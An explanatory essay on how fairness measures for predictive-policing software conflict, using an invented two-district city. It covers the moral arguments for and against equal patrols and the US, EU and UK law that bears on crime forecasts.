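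### When some of B's crime is missing from the records

A single threshold is fair only if the software estimates risk correctly in both districts. Suppose B really had crime in 20 boxes, as many as A, but the police recorded it in only half of them. Suppose also that 6 of the 10 boxes originally flagged in B had crime, the 5 in the records and 1 other.

B's true false-negative rate is then 70 percent, compared with 50 percent in A, because the software missed 14 of B's 20 crimes. B's true precision and false-positive rate are 60 percent and 5 percent. The two-to-one gap in patrols no longer reflects a difference in crime, so the forecast now fails the crime benchmark too. An auditor with only the police records would miss all of this and still calculate a false-negative rate of 50 percent in both districts. The demographic parity result does not change because, as *Underrepresentation, Label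 Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes, that measure does not depend on the true outcomes.

Demographic parity is now much closer to a standard of equal errors. The share of a district's boxes that the software flags is

p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

If two districts have the same base rate of crime but different shares flagged for patrol, at least one error rate must differ between them. Lum and Isaac's study of drug use in Oakland was such a case, so its comparison of patrols also implied a difference in missed crimes.

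Districts with equal patrols can still have unequal error rates. With 15 flags in each district, the software might have 8 hits in A and only 3 in B, and would then miss 60 percent of A's crimes and 85 percent of B's. If it had 8 hits in each district, precision and both error rates would also be equal.

When base rates differ, a forecast can satisfy demographic parity and have equal error rates only if it is no better than chance. For example, flagging 15 boxes at random in each district would catch about 15 percent of the crimes and flag about 15 percent of the quiet boxes in both districts, however much crime each had.

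Moving five flags from A to B would help less than the amount of hidden crime might suggest, because the software has no data on where that crime occurs. The new flags would catch one recorded crime and, by chance, an average of about 0.4 unrecorded ones, while A would lose two hits, so the total would fall from 16 to about 15.4. But the false-negative rates would move closer together, from 50 percent in A and 70 percent in B to 60 and about 63 percent. Parity can therefore make up for gaps in the records without anyone finding the missing crimes, but only if the two districts have about the same amount of crime. If the records are accurate, the same move produces the gap of 60 to 40 percent.

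### An equal chance of discovery

*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, by Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, proposes a standard under which a crime has the same chance of discovery in every district. A district's chance is the number of crimes that patrols discover divided by the number that happen, averaged over many days. A plan is fair if no two districts' chances differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

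If officers discover every crime in a flagged box and none elsewhere, the chance of discovery is one minus the false-negative rate. Based on the police records, the original forecast meets the standard, with a 50 percent chance in each district, while the parity plan fails it, with 40 percent in A and 60 percent in B. Once the hidden crimes are counted, the original forecast fails too, with 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B.

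The number of patrols each district should get depends on how well officers find crime. If officers search at random, the chance of discovery depends only on the number of patrols relative to the district's size, so the standard requires 15 patrols in each district, as demographic parity does. If every officer goes straight to a crime, the standard requires patrols roughly in proportion to crime, or 20 in A and 10 in B, assuming the records are complete. The researchers say that reality lies between these extremes and that officers may be better at finding crime in some districts than in others.

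With random searches, the standard can substantially reduce the number of crimes found. Thirty patrols in A would find an average of six crimes, while an even split would find 4.5. In a city with two equal-sized districts, the loss can reach half of the crimes patrols would otherwise find if one district has no crime.

The researchers found that fairness led to far fewer lost discoveries when they tested the other extreme on crime reports from 21 police districts in Philadelphia. With 50 officers, the city could keep the chances of discovery within 10 percentage points of each other without losing any discoveries. But Philadelphia had about 564 reported crimes a day, and the test assumed that each officer would find one wherever there was one left to find, so almost any way of dividing 50 officers would have found about 50 crimes. In Plainfield, where fewer than one prediction in 200 was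 correct, this kind of fairness could have led to a much greater loss of discoveries.

The standard also leaves out people who commit no crime. If the city added 20 patrols in A that did not change the chance of discovery, the plan would be just as fair by this definition. The researchers call it a minimal definition for this reason.

Applying this measure requires knowing how much crime there is, and patrols find only some of it. If ten officers in B each find a crime, the department learns only that there were at least ten. The researchers proved that, without assumptions about how crime varies, no method can guarantee nearly equal chances unless it repeatedly sends very large numbers of patrols to each district. If boxes are the units to be searched, the invented city would have to send 50 patrols to one district at a time, but it has only 30. The researchers avoided the problem by assuming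 that daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. In a simulation based on the Philadelphia data, their method found a nearly fair plan using ordinary patrols, although it still underestimated crime in every district.

### The policy that follows from each measure

The table shows what the city would do with its original forecast under each measure.

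| Measure | If the records are complete | If half of B's crime is unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Move five flags from A to B | Move five flags from A to B |
| Equal false-positive rates | Move about four flags from A to B | Move four or five flags from A to B |
| Crime benchmark | Leave the forecast alone | Move five flags from A to B |
| Equal precision | Leave the forecast alone | Flag more boxes in B |
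| Equal false-negative rates, or an equal chance of discovery | Leave the forecast alone | Move flags to B and find out where its unrecorded crime is |

The city cannot tell from police records which column applies, because the records are identical in both. Under the last three measures, it should collect better data before it decides, for instance by surveying victims in both districts. Under demographic parity, it can act at once, because the instruction is the same either way. But if B's records turn out to be complete, the police will miss 12 of A's 20 crimes instead of 10.

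These measures only compare one district with the other, so they can't show whether the software is accurate enough to keep using. Suppose a worse forecast had 2 hits from 20 flags in A and 1 hit from 10 flags in B. Both districts would have a precision of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 90 percent, and the forecast would meet the crime benchmark. But placing the same number of flags at random in each district would find about five crimes, compared with the forecast's three, so the city should drop the software for being inaccurate.

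Mayson argues that a city should also stop using past data to predict anything if the data do not reliably represent the events it wants to prevent and nobody can measure the distortion. In the example, that would apply if no survey could show how much of B's crime was missing from the old reports. The city could then divide its 30 patrols equally, as demographic parity requires.

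## Moral arguments for and against parity

A good victim survey would show how much crime district B of the invented city really has, but not whether the city owes its two districts equal patrols. Someone could defend parity even if the crime records were complete, or oppose it even if they were poor. The two sides would disagree about what patrols do to residents and why some places have more crime than others.

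### The burden on innocent residents

A patrol affects everyone nearby, and most of them have done nothing wrong. More officers on a street mean more chances of a mistaken stop, search or arrest and, rarely, of a shooting. The unequal burdens argument adds the moral premise that innocent people should bear roughly equal shares of the burden of law enforcement whatever their race. By this argument, predictive policing is unfair if its forecasts send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods, because innocent Black residents then bear more than their share.

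Opponents of racial profiling were the first to use this argument. If the police take race into account when choosing which drivers to stop, they will stop more innocent Black drivers, even if the crime statistics behind the policy are accurate and officers don't abuse anyone.

This burden remains even when the forecast is accurate. When the records for A and B are complete, ten of A's 20 flags are correct, but nearly everyone who lives in those ten boxes is innocent too. Their contact with the police is included in patrols per resident but not in the false-positive rate. Suppose each district has 10,000 residents and each crime has one offender, who lives in the district. A has 9,980 innocent residents and B has 9,990, so patrols per innocent resident are 2.002 times as high in A as in B, while patrols per resident are exactly twice as high. Since so few people commit a crime on any one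 shift, demographic parity almost equalizes the burden on innocent residents, as the argument requires.

The strongest reply is that the extra burden brings extra protection. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defended racial profiling in principle, arguing that an unequal burden is not undue if the group that bears it gains overall. The philosopher David Boonin added that Black Americans are disproportionately victims of crime and so benefit disproportionately when crime falls. This reply is more convincing for patrols than for traffic stops, because a patrol that prevents a burglary protects the same street that it burdens. But the benefits and burdens can fall on different people even on one street, since weekly police stops may make an elderly resident safer while doing little for the teenager being stopped.

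### Distrust of police records

Another argument for demographic parity is that it does not use police records, which give a distorted picture of crime. Error rates calculated from those records are distorted too, as they were when half of B's crimes were missing.

Mayson considers the premise well founded for arrests but rejects the conclusion. She thinks courts should respond to a distorted record by predicting violent crime instead of any arrest, though she admits it is unclear whether violent crime includes burglary or a bar fight. She also praises Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for concluding that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. A police department that followed her advice could stop forecasting drug offences and concentrate on car theft, which victims report much more reliably.

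Doubts about the records also don't show that two districts have equal crime, because the records could be wrong in either direction. The Independent Institute's *Predictive Policing Can Reduce Racial Discrimination*, an opinion piece, argues that minority communities are less likely to cooperate with the police, so forecasts are unlikely to be based on too many reports from them. In a 2016 Cato Institute survey, 78 percent of white Americans but only 54 percent of Black Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed. However, Black victims of violence reported a larger share of crimes than white victims in both 2023 and 2024, which suggests the opposite. A city that cannot tell which effect is larger might reasonably choose equal patrols as a cautious default, but it could not justifiably claim that equal patrols correct for errors in the records.

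### Assumptions behind the measures

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, traced disputes like this one to assumptions people seldom state. They distinguished the quality a decision should depend on from the data used to stand in for it. For a patrol, the quality is the future crime in a box on the map, and the data are police records. They called a procedure fair if cases similar in that quality get similar decisions. Formally, given two small numbers, ε and ε′, any two cases that differ by no more than ε in the quality must get decisions that differ by no more than ε′.

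Suppose two areas each have five burglaries, but the police hear about four in one and one in the other. Software that follows the records will treat the areas differently, although fairness, in the sense of treating like cases alike, requires treating them the same. Friedler and colleagues showed that designers can guarantee this kind of fairness only by assuming that the data closely match reality, a view they call "what you see is what you get". To guarantee that a procedure doesn't discriminate between groups, designers need a different assumption, "we're all equal", which holds that the groups are alike in the quality that matters even if they differ in the data.

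Someone who calculates error rates from police records assumes that the records reflect actual crime. The most direct case for parity assumes instead that differences in recorded crime don't reflect real differences between groups. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), the choice between these assumptions matters more than whether a measure compares individuals or groups. A city that trusts its records could flag equally risky map boxes alike or require risk scores to be equally reliable in every district, and both policies would accept unequal patrols where recorded crime differs.

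In court cases, nobody can directly observe who reoffended. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) therefore says that people must assume something about the true rates before judging whether a score discriminates. A city forecasting burglary, however, can partly test both assumptions with a victim survey. The national survey figures Singal cited are evidence against "we're all equal" as a description of US violence in 2008.

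People can also support demographic parity because they see equality as a goal. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness measures into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones, and recommend the second kind for decisions meant to reduce existing inequality. Equal error rates preserve bias because software that reproduced the police records perfectly would make no recorded errors about any group. It would pass a test of equal error rates even if it sent nearly every patrol to Black neighbourhoods, which would violate demographic parity.

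Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm England used to predict school exam grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting the exams. It based the grades partly on each school's past results. This held down the grades of strong pupils at weak schools, which taught a larger proportion of Black, Asian and other minority pupils. After protests, officials raised the grades to match teachers' predictions, but Wachter and colleagues point out that this did nothing about the inequality that had contributed to the schools' poor results.

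Grades are an imperfect comparison for patrols. A higher grade clearly benefits a pupil, and officials could raise one pupil's grade without lowering another's. A city with 30 patrols can give B more only by giving A fewer, and it isn't obvious which district gains. Still, equal patrols would leave the causes of A's higher crime rate in place, just as the new grades left the schools unchanged.

### Crime that results from past injustice

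Even an accurate forecast might be unfair if the predicted crime stems from an earlier wrong against the person. Hellman, a law professor, uses the term "compounding injustice" for decisions that make someone suffer again because of an earlier wrong. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she describes a parole board that knows prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. The board may be right about the risk, but if it denies such a prisoner parole for that reason, the abuse harms him a second time.

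Similar reasoning applies to neighbourhoods. After the Second World War, US government loan programmes helped millions of white families buy homes but largely excluded Black families. Segregation then concentrated poverty in places that received little investment, and many of them became violent. If the police respond by stopping more of the residents, those residents suffer again because of that exclusion. Mayson mentions, without endorsing it, a stronger version of this argument, that a state may not coerce people on the basis of a risk that society unjustly created.

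However, crime victims in these neighbourhoods suffer from the same history. A family may live on a violent street because a bank refused their grandparents a mortgage. If the city takes away patrols that would have protected them, it also compounds an injustice. The argument gives the city a reason to spare these residents further harm, but they might be better off with more protection than an equal split of patrols would give them.

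### Unequal need for protection

Opponents of parity base their main argument on this need. Under parity, the software misses more crimes in A, which already has twice as many as B. Singal attributes the higher crime rates in poor Black neighbourhoods to structural disadvantage, and argues that treating them as an error in the data does not help the people who live there. PredPol's chief executive made a similar point when he refused to adopt the more even algorithm, though he had a commercial interest in doing so. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued more broadly that the state's failure to protect Black Americans from crime had harmed them more than excessive enforcement had.

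The objection holds only if patrols prevent crime, as they seem to have done in Pittsburgh. In Shreveport, the forecasts had no detectable effect on crime, so residents might have lost little without the forecasts.

A city could also satisfy demographic parity without helping anyone. It could keep all 20 patrols in A and send ten more to B's quietest car parks. Each district would then have 20 patrols, but innocent residents of A would encounter the police as often as before, and the ten extra patrols would be guarding places where almost nothing happens. If an auditor counted flags rather than visits, the city could flag the car parks without sending anyone. A stricter version of parity could cap patrols per resident, which would prevent this but could leave a violent district with too few patrols.

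The Independent Institute recommends random patrols in areas without a history of crime, so that the police can find out whether their forecasts are wrong. It compares this with Google's search ranking, which includes 10 to 20 percent randomness so that new pages can be found. If the invented city assigned six of its 30 patrols this way, three in each district, and divided the other 24 in proportion to recorded crime, A would get 19 and B 11. That would reduce the disparity slightly while also testing the forecasts.

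### Error rates as a standard of fairness

Neither side of the argument over need relies much on error rates, but Hellman gives a moral reason to compare them. How governments weigh false positives against false negatives depends on the setting. Airport security staff search many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, while a traditional maxim of criminal law says it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. It would be unfair to apply the airport standard to Black people and the criminal law standard to white people. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate in each group, and calls it "error ratio parity" when these ratios are equal.

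The original forecast applied the same risk threshold everywhere, but its ratio was 0.25 in A and 0.11 in B because A had more crime. This difference makes it look as if the city accepted needless patrols more readily in A. With 15 flags in each district, the ratios are 0.15 in A and 0.25 in B, so the city seems to accept needless patrols more readily in B.

Hellman recognises this problem and treats unequal ratios as a warning of unfairness, not proof of it. In her view, unequal ratios give a city an additional reason to pay for better data and to ask whether past injustice caused the difference in crime. She considers equal precision less relevant to fairness because precision concerns how far an official should believe a score, not what the official should do about it.

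Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. Researchers often describe the conflict between these rates and calibration as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. Long points out that this description assumes both measures capture something important. If unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves, a city that has to accept them gives up nothing of moral value.

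The philosopher Brian Hedden also argued that predictions can be fair even if they violate most statistical measures of fairness. Suppose everyone in two rooms has a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads, and someone predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50 percent. In one room, ten coins have a 90 percent chance and ten have a 10 percent chance. In the other, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. On average, each room produces ten heads and ten predictions of heads, but the false-positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. This difference does not seem unfair to anyone in the second room, since the predictions use the best possible information about every coin. The example can also be used against demographic parity, because a room with more coins that favoured heads would get more predictions of heads, even though the same rule was applied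 to every coin.

According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply to Hedden agrees that the measures aren't necessary for fairness in every system but argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Unlike his coins, the boxes in a crime forecast aren't marked with their true risk, so a gap in error rates might mean that the software has less information about one district than another. That supports Hellman's use of error rates as a warning.

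Mayson objects that equal error rates compare the wrong people. Any demand for equality has to specify who counts as alike, and these measures do so by whether people later commit a crime, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. To equalise the rates, an official usually has to treat two people with the same risk differently because of their race. She makes a related objection to demographic parity, which treats whole groups as alike regardless of risk. She argues that anyone who wants that should openly oppose crime prediction instead of keeping it and distorting the results.

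She adds that equal error rates do not mean equal numbers of mistakes. The original forecast misses half of the crimes in each district, which leaves ten victims unprotected in A and five in B. Her arguments are good reasons not to equalise error rates when choosing patrols, but they are weaker against using error rates to audit a year of past patrols and find where the software performs badly.

### Who may refuse protection

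None of these measures shows whether one resident's safety can make up for another's burden. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would add up a policy's costs and benefits for a minority group as a whole, including crime victims whom the software never scored. Hellman disagrees with Huq and gives the example of an exam that marks too many well-prepared men as unprepared. Men who didn't take the exam may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it.

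Her distinction between people who are scored and people who are merely affected is less clear for patrols, because a place-based forecast doesn't score individuals. Residents of a flagged box are both policed and protected. Still, a teenager whom officers repeatedly stop is in much the same position as the well-prepared man with a low grade.

Another way to decide which benefits count is by consent. The philosopher Jonathan Parry imagines an attacker sawing through the cable of a lift with one passenger inside. A passer-by could save the passenger by shooting the attacker, but the passenger is committed to nonviolence and refuses to be saved this way. Parry argues that the passer-by can no longer use the passenger's survival to justify the shooting, because people may decide whether others do harm on their behalf.

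If this principle applies to policing, a city cannot justify the burdens of a patrol by pointing to protection that residents have refused. Critics who focus on biased data then overlook how the city distributes the benefits and burdens of policing and whether residents accept them. Both questions would remain even if the data were perfect.

A refusal made for a trivial or bigoted reason would not count. But Black residents can have good reasons to refuse, including experience of police mistreatment and a duty to protect their sons from it. People who have not received a fair share of society's benefits may also have a weaker duty to support its laws.

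The main difficulty is that a patrol cannot protect only the residents who want it. In another of Parry's examples, four of the five people in the lift refuse help, but the passer-by may still shoot the attacker to save the one who accepts. By the same reasoning, a small group of residents who want protection might justify a patrol that bothers hardly anyone, but not one that leads to frequent searches of their neighbours.

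Allocating police by consent would not necessarily lead to parity, because neighbourhoods that asked for more officers could fairly receive more than those that refused them. The police could also offer something that needs less consent, such as repairing a broken gate that burglars use. Criminologists call this problem-oriented policing, because it deals with the cause of a hot spot without requiring more patrols.

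### What residents say they want

Polls give some idea of how many people would refuse. In a 2020 Gallup poll, most Black Americans wanted the police to spend the same amount of time in their area as they already did, and the rest were about evenly split between more time and less.

Singal also cites a February and March 2021 survey of residents of Dallas County, Texas, and Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In Cook County, 46 percent of Black residents and 49 percent of Hispanic residents said there were too few police in their neighbourhood, compared with 26 percent of white residents. In Dallas County, 38 percent of residents said there were too few, and the answers did not vary by race. About 43 percent of people in each county thought the number of police was right, so at most about a fifth could have thought it was too high.

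These results suggest that Black and Latino residents don't see patrols simply as a harm that the police should spread more evenly. In Cook County, equal patrols could take officers away from the people most likely to say they have too few. However, the surveys covered a whole country or county, and residents of the most heavily flagged boxes may feel differently. The questions Singal reports were also about police presence in general, and someone who wants more officers nearby may not want software to send one to the same corner three times a shift.

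People can also want more police and dislike how the police behave. In the 2016 Cato survey, 56 percent of Black Americans said police tactics were too harsh. Singal describes a common complaint among Black Americans that the police are absent when needed and harass people when they do arrive. The criminologists Rod Brunson and Brian Wade, whose work the Independent Institute discusses, argue that Black communities get too much policing of minor offences and too little investigation of serious crime; counting patrols cannot reveal this problem.

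### Choosing a measure politically

Some philosophers conclude that a city must choose its fairness measure through democratic negotiation, because residents disagree and the measures conflict. They point out that ideas of fairness vary between societies. In one experiment, Indian participants were more inclined than Americans to give resources to needy people rather than deserving ones. Two cities could also disagree about whether to divide patrols by need, as the crime benchmark does, or by population.

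On this view, inviting everyone to take part on equal terms is not enough, because some groups start with less power. A city could reserve extra seats on an oversight committee for young people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Andrew Ferguson has proposed letting juries of local residents decide whether the police may use a technology. One objection is that the most violent neighbourhoods often have the fewest community organisations, so residents may need money and support before they can exercise that power.

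Negotiation gives residents a say that they don't have when an engineer chooses the formula. But an agreement can still be unfair, even if people disagree about what fairness requires. If B had more voters than A, B's residents could vote to keep all the protection for themselves or to impose all the searches on A. A city would still need limits on what a majority may do to a minority, and the unequal burdens argument is one way to justify them. Residents would also need to see the results under several measures, since an agreement to "treat districts equally" could mean 15 patrols each, or 20 in one district and 10 in the other.

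### When a patrol is a benefit or a burden

Much of the disagreement is about whether residents are better off with a patrol than without one. In the invented city, moving one of the last five flags from A to B moves a patrol from a box with a 40 percent chance of crime to one with a 20 percent chance. Suppose a patrol prevents a quarter of the crimes that would otherwise happen, and preventing a crime is worth ten points to the district. The patrol's protection is then worth 1 point in A and 0.5 in B. The table shows what remains after subtracting different burdens on residents.

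| Burden of a patrol (points) | Net value in A | Net value in B | Effect of moving the patrol to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both districts | 0.8 | 0.3 | A loses 0.8, B gains 0.3 |
| 0.7 in both districts | 0.3 | −0.2 | A loses 0.3, B loses 0.2 |
| 1.5 in both districts | −0.5 | −1.0 | A gains 0.5, B loses 1.0 |
| 1.5 in A, 0.2 in B | −0.5 | 0.3 | A gains 0.5, B gains 0.3 |

When a patrol is equally burdensome in both districts, the city loses 0.5 points overall by moving it from A to B, because it prevents less crime in B. Anyone who favours parity in these cases has to argue that sharing the burden fairly is worth that loss. This argument is most plausible in the third row, where patrols do more harm than good and A has been getting most of them. But the city would do better to cancel such a patrol than to move it.

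Residents in the third row also have a complaint that doesn't depend on a comparison with another district. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the debate includes both comparative and non-comparative complaints. A person whom officers search without good reason has a non-comparative complaint, even if officers search people just as often everywhere else.

In the last row, both districts gain from the move because officers treat A's residents worse. This is the strongest case for parity based on overall benefits, but it supports changing how officers behave even more strongly. A would gain 0.5 points if the patrol were removed, but 1.3 if the patrol's burden were reduced to the level in B, and it would keep the protection. Officers in Pittsburgh, who talked with residents and made hardly any arrests, probably imposed a much smaller burden per visit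 than officers in Shreveport, who used minor offences to gather intelligence.

Mayson would go further and have the authorities respond to risk with support wherever possible. Hellman agrees that this would make unequal errors less troubling, though she expects it to be difficult in practice. If the authorities responded to each flag by repairing a street lamp instead of sending an officer, A's residents would have little reason to object to having 20 of the 30 flags, and demographic parity would give them five fewer repairs.

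## What discrimination law and police policy compare

A city's police must obey discrimination law, whatever fairness measure the city prefers on moral grounds. Several rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom could apply to crime forecasts, but none requires equal error rates. The rule most like demographic parity was a US regulation on federally funded programmes, but the Justice Department repealed it in December 2025.

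### Unequal effects and intent in US law

An organisation can be liable for disparate impact when its policy burdens one racial group more than another, even without evidence that anyone intended it, as Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. A case usually starts with a comparison of how often the policy selects members of each group. If the gap is large, the organisation has to show that the policy serves a legitimate need. The complainant can still win by proposing another policy that would serve the need about as well with a smaller gap.

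Suppose districts A and B of the invented city differ in racial makeup. A's residents could begin a case with their 20 flags against B's 10, much as an auditor testing demographic parity would, but they would also have to convince the court that patrols are a burden. The police could invoke the crime benchmark and answer that A had twice as much recorded crime. The residents might then propose an altered forecast like the one tested in Indianapolis, and the two sides would argue over how much accuracy the police should give up for a smaller gap in flags. Either side could use error rates to show how good a forecast was, but the residents would not have to prove that the rates differed by race.

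The Constitution offers these residents much less protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees equal treatment under the law. Residents must also prove that someone intended to discriminate. This would be hard if the police department's software had no data on race, however uneven the department's patrols or mistakes were. They would have a better chance if emails showed that a commander chose the software because it would flag Black neighbourhoods.

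A police department that adopted the Indianapolis penalty to reduce the disparity could face a stronger constitutional challenge than one that left a large disparity alone. When a government deliberately uses race, courts require a compelling reason and a policy narrowly tailored to it. A court might apply this test to the penalty because it used the number of residents of each race to decide where patrols should go.

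### The repeal of the Justice Department's rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which the law defines broadly (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, 2025, *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). Police departments that take Justice Department grants must comply. From 1966, the Justice Department's regulations also barred recipients from using methods "which have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination" by race.

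Under these regulations, the department could have investigated uneven patrols without proving that anyone intended them. Residents could not sue on that ground, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could enforce only the statute's ban on intentional discrimination.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed it from the Title VI regulations without first asking for public comment, in a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025. The department argued that Congress had banned only intentional discrimination, and that organisations afraid of liability would balance their results by race, which would itself be discrimination.

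In response to the objection that unequal effects can reveal hidden discrimination, the department said that investigators and private plaintiffs could still use data on these effects as evidence of intent. Recipients are still supposed to keep racial data on who benefits from their programmes. In July 2025, the attorney general advised them to check the racial impact of neutral criteria, advice that Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* describes as in tension with the new rule. A count of patrols by neighbourhood may therefore still help residents in court, but they now also need evidence of intent.

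The repeal probably changed little for police patrols. The Department of Justice described its enforcement of the old regulations since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of its grant recipients between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, and it did not track how many concerned only disparate impact. It had made about 21,600 awards in the past four years.

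The Justice Department also has far fewer lawyers to enforce the remaining ban on intentional discrimination. Its Civil Rights Division lost about 75 percent of its attorneys between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to *Remedies Abandoned*, a Human Rights Watch report (Walk, 2026).

The U.S. Department of Transportation followed with the same change to its Title VI regulations in 2026. In July, the Education Department stopped treating the unequal effects of school policies as discrimination unless they were intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

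### The EU's ban on some predictions about people

The EU's AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling (using software to evaluate someone from personal data) or an assessment of the person's traits. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under it or the Act's other bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

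According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the police may not predict terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Under the guidelines, a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

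Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover many other tools. Police may use software to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, as when two suspects in a planned robbery have discussed buying guns online. A system that uses other information can also fall outside the ban, but the European Commission says this information must be real and substantial, so that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact.

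It is less clear how the ban would apply to a list like Chicago's, which scored people partly on their arrest records. A police lawyer could argue that arrests are verifiable facts. An opponent could reply that an arrest three years ago is no evidence of involvement in a crime today.

Place-based forecasts are outside the ban because they normally do not assess any particular person. The European Commission gives the example of software that scores areas of a city by past crime so that police can decide where to patrol. PredPol and ResourceRouter fit that description well. The ban could apply, however, if police use an area's score to profile someone who lives there. For example, software that rated a man as a likely burglar because his home was in a flagged box would count as person-based.

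Lawmakers based this ban on the principle that authorities should judge people by what they have done, not by what software predicts from their characteristics. That principle doesn't depend on a tool's accuracy or on disparities between groups. The ban would therefore apply to a tool that scored people only by their profiles, even if it were equally accurate for every racial group. It would not cover a map that sent every patrol to one minority district, however often the map was wrong.

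Police who use person-based tools that the ban doesn't cover must still meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight by trained staff. The high-risk category, as the Commission describes it, also concerns predictions about people, so it would not cover an ordinary patrol map. EU data-protection law prohibits police profiling that leads to racial discrimination, but like the AI Act's ban, it does little to protect residents from forecasts that don't profile anyone.

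### The British duty to check for bias

Before British public bodies adopt a policy, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality of opportunity. This public sector equality duty is set out in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Parliament created the original version in 2000, after an inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism.

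The Court of Appeal applied the duty to police software in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. A police officer reviewed a year of results and classified each alert as correct or false.

| Sex of the person who triggered the alert | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
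|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Female | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

By these figures, the software's precision was 34 percent for men and 18 percent for women. But the officer told the court that he had seen no bias. He pointed out that several of the false alerts for women involved two faces so generic that the software often confused them with others. White people accounted for 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the false ones.

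The judges replied that he was using the wrong statistics, because the police did not know the sex or race of everyone the cameras had scanned. An auditor needs to know how many people in each group were scanned to calculate the group's false-positive rate, the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. The same alerts could come from software that was worse for women or worse for men, depending on how many of each were scanned. If the cameras scanned 10,000 men and 5,000 women, the rate was about 1.2 percent for men and 1.7 percent for women. If they scanned 5,000 men and 10,000 women, it was about 2.5 percent for men and 0.8 percent for women.

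The police could not recover the totals, because the system deleted the data of people who did not trigger an alert to protect their privacy. The judges accepted this but said that the software still needed testing. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of the faces used to train the software, but the judges ruled that the police still had their own duty to find out whether it was biased. An officer checked every alert before anyone was stopped, but the judges ruled that this did not remove the duty either, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

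The Court of Appeal declared that the police had breached the duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was in fact biased. A lower court had excused the police because nobody had given them a particular reason to suspect bias. The Court of Appeal rejected this excuse because the duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss. By the same reasoning, a British police force that bought patrol software could not excuse itself by saying that no critic had found unequal error rates.

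The judges also wrote that public bodies must consider whether a seemingly neutral policy could have a disproportionate impact on some groups. Such policies would include a forecast that sends most patrols to minority neighbourhoods, so a force has reason to examine both patrols and errors. It doesn't have to equalise either, and it can decide how much weight to give the likely effects as long as it has considered them rigorously.

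A force could test face-recognition software on photographs of people whose identities it already knew, but it has no equally complete record of crime for testing a patrol forecast. The duty does not require an impossible test, but the force could still take a reasonable step, such as surveying victims.

### Reasons for bans and cancellations

On 23 June 2020, the city council of Santa Cruz, California, voted unanimously to bar police from using face recognition and predictive policing. At the meeting, officials made one argument about error rates and another about patrols. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020), a council report cited a federal study that found some face recognition systems were 100 times more likely to misidentify people of African and Asian descent.

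Mayor Justin Cummings told the local newspaper Good Times, in *Was It Racist?*, that biased policing produces biased data, and that predictive policing software trained on that data would probably harm communities of colour. Equal error rates calculated from police records would not have answered his objection, because he distrusted the records.

Zach Friend, a county supervisor who had been the police department's crime analyst, was more worried about crimes missing from the records. He said people were more likely to report crime in the upper Westside than in Beach Flats, and suggested this could be due to poor relations with the police. He also recalled that the software had reduced patrols in neighbourhoods that might previously have had too many. If he was right, comparing patrols before and after the software was introduced could have supported its use, but neither he nor the mayor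 gave figures.

The police chief, Andy Mills, told the Los Angeles Times that the software might have been effective if officers had worked with residents to solve problems, but that they had used it "to do purely enforcement". Courthouse News quoted him as saying that predictive policing destroys the relationship between police and the community. A fairer distribution of patrols would not have met this objection. A sergeant recalled that many officers had stopped using the software before Mills arrived in 2017 because they did not think it worked.

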